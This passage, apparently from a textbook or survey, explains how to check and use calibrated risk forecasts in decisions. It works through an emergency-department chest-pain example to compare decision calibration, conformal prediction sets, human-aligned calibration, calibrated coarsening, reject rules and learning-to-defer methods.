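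Calibration also gives a weaker guarantee to an expert than to someone with no other information, as the computer scientist Jessica Hullman pointed out in a November 2024 blog post. A decision-maker who sees only a calibrated forecast can do no better than act as if it were true. But a physician who has examined her patients may be able to tell which of those given a 2% risk are really at 3.5%, and then she should not treat them all alike. Hullman adds that a physician may have to defend her decision about one patient, while calibration describes only groups. For experts, some researchers propose a stricter form of calibration that also accounts for the expert's own confidence.

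### Calibration aimed at decisions

If only errors that change an action cause harm, the check can focus on those errors. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea for predictions with many possible outcomes, such as seven kinds of skin lesion. Checking full calibration would mean grouping patients by all seven predicted probabilities and comparing those probabilities with how often each kind of lesion occurred in the group. The data needed for this grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

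Zhao and colleagues' alternative, decision calibration, groups patients by the action that the forecasts lead to. Within each group, the average forecast must match the average outcome. The loss a hospital computes from the forecasts then equals, on average, the loss it will suffer. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls this guarantee "no surprises". The hospital also cannot do better by acting as if its losses were different. Zhao and colleagues require both guarantees for every possible set of losses with a given number of actions, so that one company can supply forecasts to hospitals that weigh errors differently.

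The emergency department's machine fails this test. It recommended discharge for the 7,000 patients whose estimated risk was below 2.4% and forecast 62 events among them, a loss of 0.89 per patient. There were 83 events, so the actual loss was 1.19 per patient.

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm repairs a model by searching for the division of cases into actions where the forecasts are furthest off on average. It shifts the forecasts in each part by the average error there, then searches again. They tested it on skin images with a network that was about 90% accurate. For a choice between treating and not treating, the true loss was generally much higher than the loss predicted from the forecasts, but the two almost matched after recalibration. The decisions improved only slightly. Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds for the average over a hospital's patients, so the hospital cannot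 promise any one patient a low expected loss.

Later work found this goal harder to reach in general than it first seemed. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) showed that checking decision calibration can take an impractical amount of computation even with only two actions, although it needs a reasonable amount of data. Other researchers have focused on yes-or-no outcomes and measured miscalibration by the losses it causes. Gopalan and Hu describe one such measure, the calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone could lose by trusting the forecasts, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

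This measure depends on how far the true frequency lies on the wrong side of a threshold. Take a threshold t and a group of cases whose true frequency is q:

- if the forecast is at or below t but q is above it, count q − t
- if the forecast is above t but q is below it, count t − q
- otherwise count nothing

Averaging this quantity over all cases gives a result for each threshold, and the calibration decision loss is between one and two times the largest of these results. Similarly, the loss from wrongly discharging a chest-pain patient is 82 × (q − t), where 82 comes from the department's loss table. With q at 4% and t at 2.44%, this gives the 1.28 found earlier.

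Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, address a problem with estimating this measure from records. If every patient has a slightly different forecast, each is a group of one, with an observed frequency of either 0 or 100%. Even a perfect model then looks badly miscalibrated, however many patients there are. They round the forecasts to a grid and have the decision-maker act on the rounded values. The error in the estimate then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases.

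That may still be too coarse for the department. With 10,000 patients, the error is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. This is one point on a scale where an event at home counts as 100, and discharge and observation often differ by only a point or two. A company that sells one model to many hospitals needs a worst-case measure of this kind, but a hospital that knows its own losses will get a more precise answer by checking its thresholds directly.

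### Choosing a threshold when the forecasts may be wrong

Some miscalibration will remain after any repair, so the department might also move its threshold. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, ask which threshold minimizes the worst possible regret if forecasts can be off by up to α. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight.

If a patient's forecast is 2% and forecasts can be wrong by 3 percentage points, her true probability is between 0 and 5%. If the department discharges her and the truth is 5%, the loss is 5.0 instead of the 2.9 from observation, a regret of 2.1. If it observes her and the truth is 0, the regret is 2.0. Observation is slightly safer because its worst regret is smaller, although 2% is below the usual threshold for observation. If forecasts could be wrong by only 2 points, the worst regret would be 1.28 from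 discharge and still 2.0 from observation, so the department should discharge her.

For a low threshold t, the general rule is:

| Largest possible error α | Threshold to use | In the department, where t is 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to t | t | Unchanged for errors up to 2.4 points |
| Between t and 2t | 2t − α | 1.9% for errors of 3 points |
| 2t or more | 0 | Observe everyone for errors of 4.9 points or more |

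Thresholds near 100% move up in the same way, and those in the middle do not move. If the department knows only the average error, the rule is even more cautious, because all of the error might be among patients near the threshold.

Rothblum and Yona tested the idea on trial data from 2,159 people with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom had died within six months. They trained a model without telling it which patients had suffered from hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). Its forecasts were much less accurate for those patients, and at some thresholds acting on them was worse than ignoring the model and treating everyone or no one. Using a threshold that allowed for an average error of 20 points nearly eliminated this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, allowing for a large error removed much of its benefit, and the rule based on the largest error often made decisions worse. The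 allowance should therefore be based on a calibration check on similar patients. If the errors are concentrated in one group, as with diabetes above, correcting that group's forecasts is better than moving everyone's threshold.

### Probabilities from language models

The same checks apply when the probability comes from a general-purpose AI model. Cen and colleagues note that the outputs of many neural networks are treated as probabilities simply because they lie between 0 and 1. An AI agent that uses such a number to decide whether to act, or to set a cautious bound on the harm it could do, relies on the number being a real probability.

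Probability estimates are hard to check against real cases, which show only whether something happened, not how likely it was. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) introduced a dataset that avoids this problem by using questions whose correct probabilities are known. In a simple item, a collection holds 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another, and the model must give the probability that a randomly drawn object is of the first kind. Harder items require conditional probabilities or several updates on new evidence. The dataset contains 92 problems in 365 wordings.

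The main model tested, Jev, belongs to a new class of AI models that return probabilities instead of text. Its accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. Jev was off by an average of 8 percentage points when Porcedda asked for the probability that a statement was true, 11 points when it had to grade the statement on ten levels from completely false to completely true, and 24 points when it had to divide its probability between "True" and "False". In that last format, an open-source model called SemIf was off by 37 points. Rewording a problem without changing its content also moved Jev's answers, by an average of 4 points in the best format and 10 in the worst.

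Porcedda argues that the True/False format does worst because its two options leave no room for uncertainty. Since the dataset has no third option, Porcedda uses the ten-level answers to estimate how much probability Jev would have left unresolved, and treats that share as missing from the True/False answers. Correcting for it cuts the average error from 24 points to 12. Porcedda fitted the correction to the same benchmark used to score it, so it may work less well elsewhere, and the fit does not prove that the model represents uncertainty in this way.

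The unresolved share can still change a decision. In Porcedda's example, a program must act as if a statement is true, act as if it is false, or defer to a person. A wrong action has a loss of 100, and deferring has a loss of 45. Jev's raw answer is 63.2%, so acting as if the statement is true has the lowest expected loss, 36.8. The corrected probability is 40%, so acting as if the statement is false becomes the best choice, with an expected loss of 40. If the program keeps the unresolved share, the probability could be anywhere from 40% to 76.7%. The worst-case expected loss is then 60 for acting as if the statement is true and 76.7 for acting as if it is false, so a program that minimizes the worst-case expected loss should defer.

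These problems include all the numbers needed, so they test whether a model can turn given evidence into a probability, not whether it knows how often chest pain leads to a heart attack. Even so, the average error in the best format is 8 percentage points, more than three times the department's 2.4% threshold. Errors may be smaller for rare events, but the department would have to show that on its own patients before using such a model to send anyone home.

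## Showing the risks to the person who decides

Once the department has checked its estimates, it must decide what the physician sees on the screen. For the woman of 58, it could use any of four forms. (The risk of admission is now 8.1, because the department raised the loss for a needless admission.)

| Form | What the physician sees | What she cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of each action | Discharge 5.0, observation 2.9, admission 8.1 | Whether the figures already reflect what she has noticed at the bedside |
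| Coarse category | "Medium risk" | Whether the probability is 3% or 30% |
| Recommendation | "Observe" | How close the decision is |
| Prediction set | "Muscle strain or acid reflux" | Which cause is likelier, and what she would miss if both are wrong |

If "medium" covers risks from 2.4% to 37.5%, observation is the best action for every patient in the category, so the label amounts to a recommendation to observe. With any other boundaries, some patients who need different actions get the same label.

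### How to build a prediction set

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. Conformal prediction works with any model, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated, so it appeals to designers who have too little data to calibrate a probability for each of many possible answers.

Suppose a program gives a probability to each possible cause of chest pain. The hospital takes 19 past patients whose true cause it knows and whom the developers did not use to build the program. It then follows three steps:

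1. For each patient, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true cause. A high score means a poor prediction.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 18th as the cut-off. (The position is 90% of one more than the number of patients, rounded up if necessary.) Here the 18th score is 0.80.
3. For a new patient, list every cause with a score of 0.80 or less, which means every cause to which the program gives at least 20%.

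For the woman of 58, the result might be:

| Possible cause | Program's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 52% | 0.48 | Yes |
| Acid reflux | 30% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Heart disease | 13% | 0.87 | No |
| Clot in the lung | 5% | 0.95 | No |

If the new patient resembles the other 19, the score of her true cause is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The list includes her true cause whenever that score is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

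### What the guarantee says about one patient

The 90% describes the method over many patients and many samples of past cases, not the chance that this woman has muscle strain or reflux. The program's estimate of that chance is only 82%. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) applies the percentage to a single case, stating that a 95% set of two diseases means the disease is one of them "with 95% probability". Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call this kind of reading a mistake.

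The average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have heart disease. If the sets contain the true cause for 855 of the other 900 patients but for only 45 of those with heart disease, the overall rate is 90%. The physician would still be wrong to rely on the sets to rule out heart disease, because they omit it for 55 of the 100 patients who have it. A hospital can require a 90% rate within each of several groups it names beforehand, though this takes more data. No method can guarantee the rate for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data arise.

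The guarantee also depends on the past cases. With only 19 of them, the cut-off has about a one in twelve chance of covering fewer than 80% of future patients. If the hospital starts receiving older or sicker patients, the argument about ranks no longer holds.

Sets of possible outcomes for an action must also account for the choices physicians made in the past. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) builds its sets from past cases in which the proposed action was taken, and weights those cases to correct for how often decision-makers chose that action in similar cases. For example, a set of outcomes after discharge would be based on discharged patients, with extra weight on those whose records resemble those of patients physicians seldom sent home.

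### Sets compared with probabilities

Hullman and colleagues point out that a physician can work out the risk of each action from calibrated probabilities but not from a set, because a set doesn't show which of its members are more likely.

In their example, half of all cases are type A, a third are B and a sixth are C, and the machine returns a 95% set containing B and C. One person might keep B twice as likely as C and split the 95% between them, giving 63% to B, 32% to C and the remaining 5% to A. Another might treat B and C as equally likely and forget A. The guarantee supports neither calculation, though someone could learn from the records how often each type occurred when the machine returned this set. She would then be relying on those frequencies, not the guarantee.

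Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that people who want to protect themselves against the worst case should assume the true outcome is in the given set and choose the action whose worst loss is smallest. This rule works badly in the emergency department. If the set contains only "no event", the rule leads to discharge. If it contains both outcomes, the worst losses are 100 for discharge, 20 for observation and 10 for admission, so the rule leads to admission. It never leads to observation, whatever the probability of an event.

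*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) refines the rule to choose the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst probabilities that fit the coverage rate. But according to the paper, people who only want to minimize expected loss do best by acting on calibrated forecasts.

The case for sets is stronger when there are many possible answers and little time. A doctor looking at a photograph of a rash can't consider a thousand conditions, and a short list may remind her of one she would have overlooked. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that make a treatment dangerous, or to decide who should stay in hospital. The measured benefits are small, however. In an image-labelling experiment that they describe, sets had their largest advantage over a plain list of the model's top answers on unfamiliar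 kinds of image, and even there accuracy differed by only 4 percentage points. (Some systems go further and require the person to choose from the set, which takes away some of her authority.)

For the chest-pain patient, then, it is better to show the risks of the three actions than a 90% set. The choice is among three known options, and the danger is an unlikely outcome that the set can leave out.

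### When calibrated figures mislead a person who knows more

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that a sensible person with private information can be unable to make the best decisions with calibrated probabilities. A sensible person here is one who does not become less willing to act when the machine's confidence or her own goes up.

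This can happen in a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients. The machine reports a 3% risk for half of them and a 6% risk for the other half, who have an abnormal electrocardiogram. Before seeing the figure, the physician is either worried or unworried about each patient.

| Machine's figure | Physician | Patients | Events | True rate | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Unworried | 800 | 24 | 3% | Observe |
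| 3% | Worried | 200 | 6 | 3% | Observe |
| 6% | Unworried | 500 | 5 | 1% | Discharge |
| 6% | Worried | 500 | 55 | 11% | Observe |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, with 30 events in the first thousand patients and 60 in the second. The physician's worry is also informative, since 8.7% of the patients who worry her have an event, compared with 2.2% of the others. But her lack of worry means different things in the two halves. When the electrocardiogram is abnormal, she is unworried because the patient has told her it has looked that way for years. When it is normal, she is going by how well the patient looks, which does not help predict events.

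To decide correctly, she would have to observe the patients who don't worry her when the machine reports a 3% risk and discharge them when it reports 6%, which nobody who trusts the machine would do. The best she can do without treating a lower reported risk as the higher one is to discharge all of these patients. This adds a loss of 368 over the 2,000 patients, nearly as much as the loss from four heart events at home.

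Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez address the problem by calibrating the machine separately within each level of the person's own confidence. The hospital groups past cases by how worried the physician was and by the machine's output, then replaces each output with the rate of events in that group. The machine would then show 1% for the unworried patients with an abnormal electrocardiogram and 11% for the worried ones. The physician can apply the 2.4% threshold to these figures and make the right decision every time.

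This requires someone to record how worried the physician is before she sees the figure, so that the machine can use her view. It also requires enough past cases at every level of worry. The proof treats her knowledge as a single level of confidence, but a physician who remembers why she is unworried could correct for the old electrocardiogram herself. In a busy department, though, she may remember only that the patient seemed fine.

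### Tests of human-aligned confidence

The proof needs only a weaker condition, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call alignment. Alignment means that the true rate never falls when the machine's confidence and the person's both stay the same or rise. They looked for alignment in existing data from 471 people who used a machine's advice to judge paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and census records. They measured success by the AUC, the ranking measure described earlier.

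| Task | Average misalignment | Machine alone | Person alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.00006 | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
| Art | 0.00045 | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 0.0038 | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Census | 0.0090 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

People beat the machine only on the cities task, where alignment was best, and by just 0.3 points. The other results fit the theory less well. People with advice almost matched the machine on the census task, which had the worst alignment, but fell well short of it on the art task, where alignment was better. The four tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of alignment.

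In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), the same researchers, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, therefore ran an experiment in which they recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw a calibrated machine's probability that it was red and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which 21 cards to show. Players whose first guess was the poorer bet ended with a better guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups than in the badly aligned one.

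That comparison changed what the players knew, which a hospital cannot do. In a more useful test, another group of players saw the same kind of misleading cards, but the experimenters recalibrated the machine separately for each level of the players' confidence. These players made the better guess only about 2 percentage points more often than players with the original machine. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was good and weak when it was poor. Recalibration removed only part of the misalignment, so a finer correction might help more.

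Alignment may also help people learn. Someone with three levels of confidence and a machine that shows 100 different values has 300 combinations to learn about. With perfect alignment, she has to learn only three thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proved that the losses during learning then need not grow with the number of values the machine can show. The paper tested this by running learning algorithms on data from earlier studies, so we don't yet know whether people learn faster too.

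### Whether displayed confidence improves decisions

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews two early experiments on showing people a model's confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that it helped people trust the model more appropriately but was not enough to improve the joint decisions. People also needed knowledge of their own that could make up for the model's errors. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people did better when the model appeared more confident than it was. If people give a machine too little weight, exaggerating its confidence can offset this, but it gives them false figures.

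Nizri and colleagues tried a related correction for the way people perceive probabilities. In prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is about 0.71 for Americans. By this formula, 5% feels like 11%. The researchers reversed the formula, so that the figure on the screen would feel like the true one.

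In one of their two experiments, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Ordinary calibration had cut the model's average calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, but people's choices still didn't match the forecasts well. Their choices followed the forecasts significantly more closely with the added correction than with any other version. People reported about the same level of trust in every version.

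A closer match with the forecast does not necessarily lead to a better decision, and the correction would be dangerous in the emergency department. To make a 5% risk feel like 5%, the screen would have to show about 1.6%. A physician who compared 1.6% with the 2.4% threshold would send the 58-year-old woman home.

People can also learn to correct a machine's figures themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from a machine's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them after each of 50 rounds whether it was.

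| Machine's confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Players learned to discount an overconfident machine about as well as they learned to read an ordinary one. When high confidence meant that the machine was probably wrong, 44% of them failed to learn the pattern. The physician with the old electrocardiograms would have to learn a similar reversal for some of her patients, and she would learn it much more slowly. The players found out at once whether the machine was right, and it was wrong half the time, whereas among 50 patients with a 2% risk, only one on average will have an event, perhaps weeks after going home.

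Adding an explanation to the machine's answer does not reliably help either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the machine's answer were right 49.8% of the time, although they knew the machine had been right in about 76% of past cases. Explanations made people more confident but not more accurate (48.8%).

### Calibrated coarsening

If people misread a precise figure in a predictable way, a designer can show them less detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose merging the risk levels on each side of a carefully chosen threshold, so that the person sees only whether the score is above or below it.

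Suppose a bank loses as much by refusing a good borrower as by accepting a bad one, so it should approve anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 50%. A machine scores that chance from 0 to 100. A loan officer who dislikes an application gives the score too little weight and approves only if it is above 70, so she wrongly refuses applicants who score between 50 and 70. If the machine shows her only that the score is above 50, it could be anything from 51 to 99. That is more encouraging than seeing a score of 55, so she approves. This doesn't deceive her, because the message is true and she knows the threshold.

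Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best threshold is close to the one someone with only the machine's score would use. The designer therefore doesn't need to know which bias the officer has. They tested this with 149 loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience. Each judged ten real applications in each of five conditions.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
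|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full score | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

The message at 50 also saved about three seconds per application compared with the full score. The results at 30 and 70 show that the benefit came from the choice of threshold and not from simplicity alone. But the machine alone would have been right 82% of the time, because the specialists had no useful information that it lacked. Coarsening recovered about a third of what the specialists lost by not following the full score, so a bank free to automate these decisions would have done better still. A fact-checking experiment with a similar design found no benefit from coarsening.

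The obvious objection is that the designer steers the decision. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe the method as "pushing" people towards the choice that a perfect reasoner would make. In their trial, the specialists and the designer wanted the same thing, since each correct decision earned the specialist ten cents. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that their mathematics also covers a designer with different aims, although the person might then start to second-guess the message. A company worried about lawsuits could set the chest-pain threshold at 1% and fill the observation beds with patients who would go home under a threshold based on the department's own losses.

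Even a full set of risks influences the person who reads it, but coarsening also removes the figure she would need to disagree intelligently. A physician who sees only "above 2.4%" cannot combine the machine's estimate with what she has seen, or apply the losses of a patient who dreads hospitals. Coarsening is easiest to defend when the person has little private information, everyone accepts the same losses, and the law still requires a human decision. Even then, the full figure should be available on request. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose, 69 wanted the full score, 45 wanted the simple message, and 35 wanted no help.

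### Fitting the support to the individual

Dreyfuss and Hoong found that men gained nearly four times as much from the machine as women did, although the two groups did equally well without it. This difference suggests that one display will not suit everyone. Using a statistical model, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist would raise accuracy by a further 2.5 points.

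*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested personalized support on 80 people. The tool, Modiste, decides for each case whether a person works alone or sees some form of help, such as a model's answer. It starts with no knowledge of the person. It records whether each of their answers was right, and for a new case it looks up how they did on similar cases with each kind of help. It mostly chooses the kind with the fewest errors, but sometimes tries another to learn how well it works.

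Thirty of the participants classified pictures of animals. The researchers set up this task in the tool's favour by corrupting pictures of different animals for different sources of help, so that no single source was best throughout. Participants made significantly fewer errors with the better version of Modiste than with any fixed choice of help or a policy based on the average person. The other 50 answered quiz questions in mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, with or without a language model's answers. Modiste did better than leaving people to answer alone, but no better than always showing them the language model's answers, because most people did better with those answers.

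Modiste needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right. The quiz players answered 60 questions and got feedback after every one. Sixty patients with a 5% risk would have about three heart events, too few to show whether a particular physician does better with or without the machine's figures. A hospital could more realistically let many physicians choose their own displays and pool their results to see which choices go with better decisions.

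## Choosing which cases the machine decides alone

A display helps only if someone has time to read it. On a busy shift the physician doesn't have time for every patient, so the department must also choose which cases the machine decides alone and which it defers to her.

### Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases

Early machines for reading printed characters raised the same problem, because they could either guess at a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a clerk. C. K. Chow published the best rule for choosing between the two in 1970. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits that paper with the idea of assigning a penalty to each rejected case as well as to each error. Hellman and Raviv (1970) restated the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. The machine should reject a case when the probability of its most likely answer is below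 a threshold, which depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection.

Suppose misreading a letter costs $10 and having a clerk read it costs $1. If the machine is 85% sure of its reading, relying on it has an expected cost of 0.15 × $10 = $1.50, so the clerk is cheaper. If the machine is 95% sure, the expected cost is $0.50, so it should decide alone. The threshold is 90%, where both options have an expected cost of $1.

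Hellman and Raviv also derived a limit on the clerk's workload. The machine would have at least a 10% chance of misreading each letter it passes on. So if it would misread 2% of all letters if it had to read every one itself, it can pass on at most 20% of them.

All of this assumes that the machine's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposed a separate threshold for each kind of answer.

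For chest pain, a worse defect of the simple rule is that it treats all errors alike. The machine gives the 58-year-old woman a 95% chance of not having a heart event. With a threshold of 90%, it would decide her case alone, as it would for everyone else with a risk below 10%, although this group includes the patients whom a wrong discharge could kill.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A rule from 1999 gives each kind of error its own value and treats asking as one more action. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to put a meeting in the calendar. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment. With invented losses, the choice looks like this:

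| LookOut's action | Loss if the user wants an appointment | Loss if not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Fill in the appointment | 0 | 4 |

LookOut should do nothing when the probability is below 17%, ask when it is between 17% and 75%, and act above 75%. These thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else. If that raises the loss from 4 to 8, LookOut should act only above 87.5%. With the table's original losses for acting and doing nothing, LookOut should never ask if the loss from asking is above 2.4, because one of the other two options is better at every probability.

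LookOut's users knew whether they wanted an appointment, but a physician doesn't know whether her patient will have a heart attack, so the value of asking her depends on how good she is at finding out.

### What a review is worth

The general rule is to send a case to a person when the expected improvement in the decision is larger than the cost of the review. The expected improvement is

lowest risk without the review − average, over the possible findings, of the lowest risk after each finding

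This can't be negative if the department uses the findings properly, since it can always ignore one.

Suppose each review by the physician adds 0.5 to the department's losses, on the department's own scale. She flags 80% of the patients who will have an event and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among patients with the same outcome, she is equally likely to flag those the machine rated high-risk and those it rated low-risk, so her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's.

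Without a review, the woman of 58 stays for observation at a risk of 2.90. With one, there are two possibilities:

| Physician's finding | Chance of it | Probability of an event afterwards | Best action | Risk of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags her | 13.5% | 29.6% | Observe | 7.33 |
| Clears her | 86.5% | 1.2% | Discharge | 1.16 |

The average risk is 0.135 × 7.33 + 0.865 × 1.16, or 1.99. The review lets her go home safely most of the time, and it is worth doing because it improves the decision by 0.91, which is more than the 0.5 penalty for reviewing.

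The same sum gives the lowest probability at which a review pays. Near the bottom of the range, the machine alone would discharge, at a risk of 100p. With a review, the department observes the patients whom the physician flags and discharges those she clears. Flagged patients contribute 0.8p × 20 + 0.1(1 − p) × 2 to the expected loss, and cleared patients who have an event contribute 0.2p × 100. Adding the cost of the review gives 0.7 + 35.8p, which is less than 100p once p is above 0.7 / 64.2, or 1.1%. Repeating this for the other actions gives the full division:

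| Machine's probability | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Below 1.1% | The machine discharges |
| 1.1% to 7.6% | The physician reviews |
| 7.6% to 12.8% | The machine orders observation |
| 12.8% to 66.2% | The physician reviews |
| Above 66.2% | The machine admits |

The gap in the middle may look like a mistake. A patient at 10% has twice the risk of the woman of 58, yet the machine handles him alone. If the physician flagged him, his probability would rise to 47% and he would go to a ward, but at 47% a ward bed is only a little better than observation. If she cleared him, it would fall to 2.4%, where discharge and observation are almost tied. The review would improve his decision by only 0.28, which is less than it costs. For a patient at 80%, it would improve nothing, because even after she cleared him his probability would be 47% and he would still be admitted. (He needs a doctor urgently,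 but for treatment, not to decide whether he stays.)

Like Pauker and Kassirer's tests, a review is useful only if it can change the action. The change must also matter, so the patients at the highest risk are not necessarily the best ones to review. If a hospital had its physicians check the machine's highest scores first, they would spend their time on decisions they could not improve.

The ranges also depend on the reviewer:

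| Review | Lower range | Upper range |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.5, finds 80% of events | 1.1% to 7.6% | 12.8% to 66.2% |
| Costs 0.5, finds 50% of events | 1.7% to 3.1% | 19.6% to 47.1% |
| Costs 1.0, finds 80% of events | 1.9% to 4.5% | 18.6% to 59.5% |

If the reviewer finds only half of the events, the 58-year-old woman falls outside both ranges. Her probability would still be 2.8% after the reviewer cleared her, which is above the threshold for observation, so the review could not change the decision.

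These figures are optimistic because they assume that the physician and the machine make independent errors and that someone combines her finding with the machine's estimate. If both rely on the electrocardiogram, they will tend to miss the same patients, and her findings will add less than the table implies. When she clears the 71-year-old man, combining her finding with the machine's estimate lowers his probability from 40% to 13%, so he should still stay for observation. If she instead went by her own finding, admitting him if she flagged him and sending him home if not, his expected loss would be 11.7 before counting the review, compared with 8.8 if the machine alone had decided and admitted him.

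### Learning to defer

The calculation uses the same 80% and 10% for every patient, but a physician is better with some patients than with others. Learning-to-defer methods use past cases to estimate where the person does better than the machine, and divide the work accordingly. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced this approach as an improvement on methods like Chow's, which assign the same penalty to every case passed to a person. A fixed penalty is correct only if the person's expected loss is the same in every case, for example because the person is always right.

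Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as

system loss = average of [(1 − r) × machine's loss + r × person's loss]

where r is 1 if the machine defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. The person's loss can include a charge for her time. If all mistakes are equally bad and her time is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right, given what the record contains, as the machine's likeliest answer. If her time has a cost, her advantage must exceed it.

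Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Deferring those cases to a doctor seems sensible unless the doctor is even worse at them. The table uses invented percentages and counts each review as a loss of 5 points of accuracy.

| Lesion | Machine right | Doctor right | Who decides with a fixed 80% cut-off | Who should decide |
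|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 85% | 97% | Machine | Doctor |
| Growth without pigment | 70% | 60% | Doctor | Machine |
| Scaly patch | 70% | 92% | Doctor | Doctor |

The fixed cut-off assigns two of the three cases wrongly. No other cut-off would get all three right, because the machine is equally confident about the growth and the patch, but only one of them should go to the doctor. The same reasoning applies to bias. Madras and colleagues suggest that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer that group's cases less often.

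One way to apply the rule is to train one model to make the diagnosis and another to predict whether the doctor will be right, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can cause more errors than necessary when the diagnostic model is simple. In their example, the doctor classifies the larger of two groups of patients perfectly, and the machine can only separate sick from healthy with a straight line. A line fitted to all the patients fits neither group. It would be better to train the machine on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the doctor.

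Their method therefore trains both parts together by adding "defer" to the list of possible diagnoses. When the doctor was right about a training case, both the correct diagnosis and deferral lower the training score. When she was wrong, only the correct diagnosis lowers it. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises this score follows the best rule.

Before adopting a specialised model, a hospital should consider that the model may be weak on the cases it was trained to defer, which makes it a poor substitute when the doctor is away. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) adds that most of these methods learn once, from old records, for one model and one person. A division of work fitted to one doctor may therefore be wrong for her replacement.

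### The part that chooses must also be calibrated

The rejector is the part of the system that chooses whether the machine or the person decides each case. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how accurate the rejector has to be. Handing each case to one or the other leaves the calibration of both intact, but the system then depends on the rejector's estimate of how likely the person is to be right.

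Suppose the machine is right for 80% of patients of every age. The physician is right for 90% of those under 50 and 60% of those over 50, and the two groups are the same size. A rejector that uses only her average accuracy, 75%, is calibrated overall, but it never defers to her, so 80% of the decisions are right. A rejector that is calibrated within each age group defers to her on the younger patients, and 85% of the decisions are right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, in general, the rejector must be calibrated on groups fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the machine is.

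Now suppose the physician's advantage depends on whether she has treated the patient before, and the record doesn't show this. She is right for 90% of the patients she knows and 60% of the others. No rejector that sees only the record can tell the two groups apart, so the system stays at 80% accuracy although 85% is possible. The shortfall disappears only if the private information never changes whether she or the machine is more accurate. If she were right for 82% of the patients she doesn't know, for example, deferring every patient to her would be correct.

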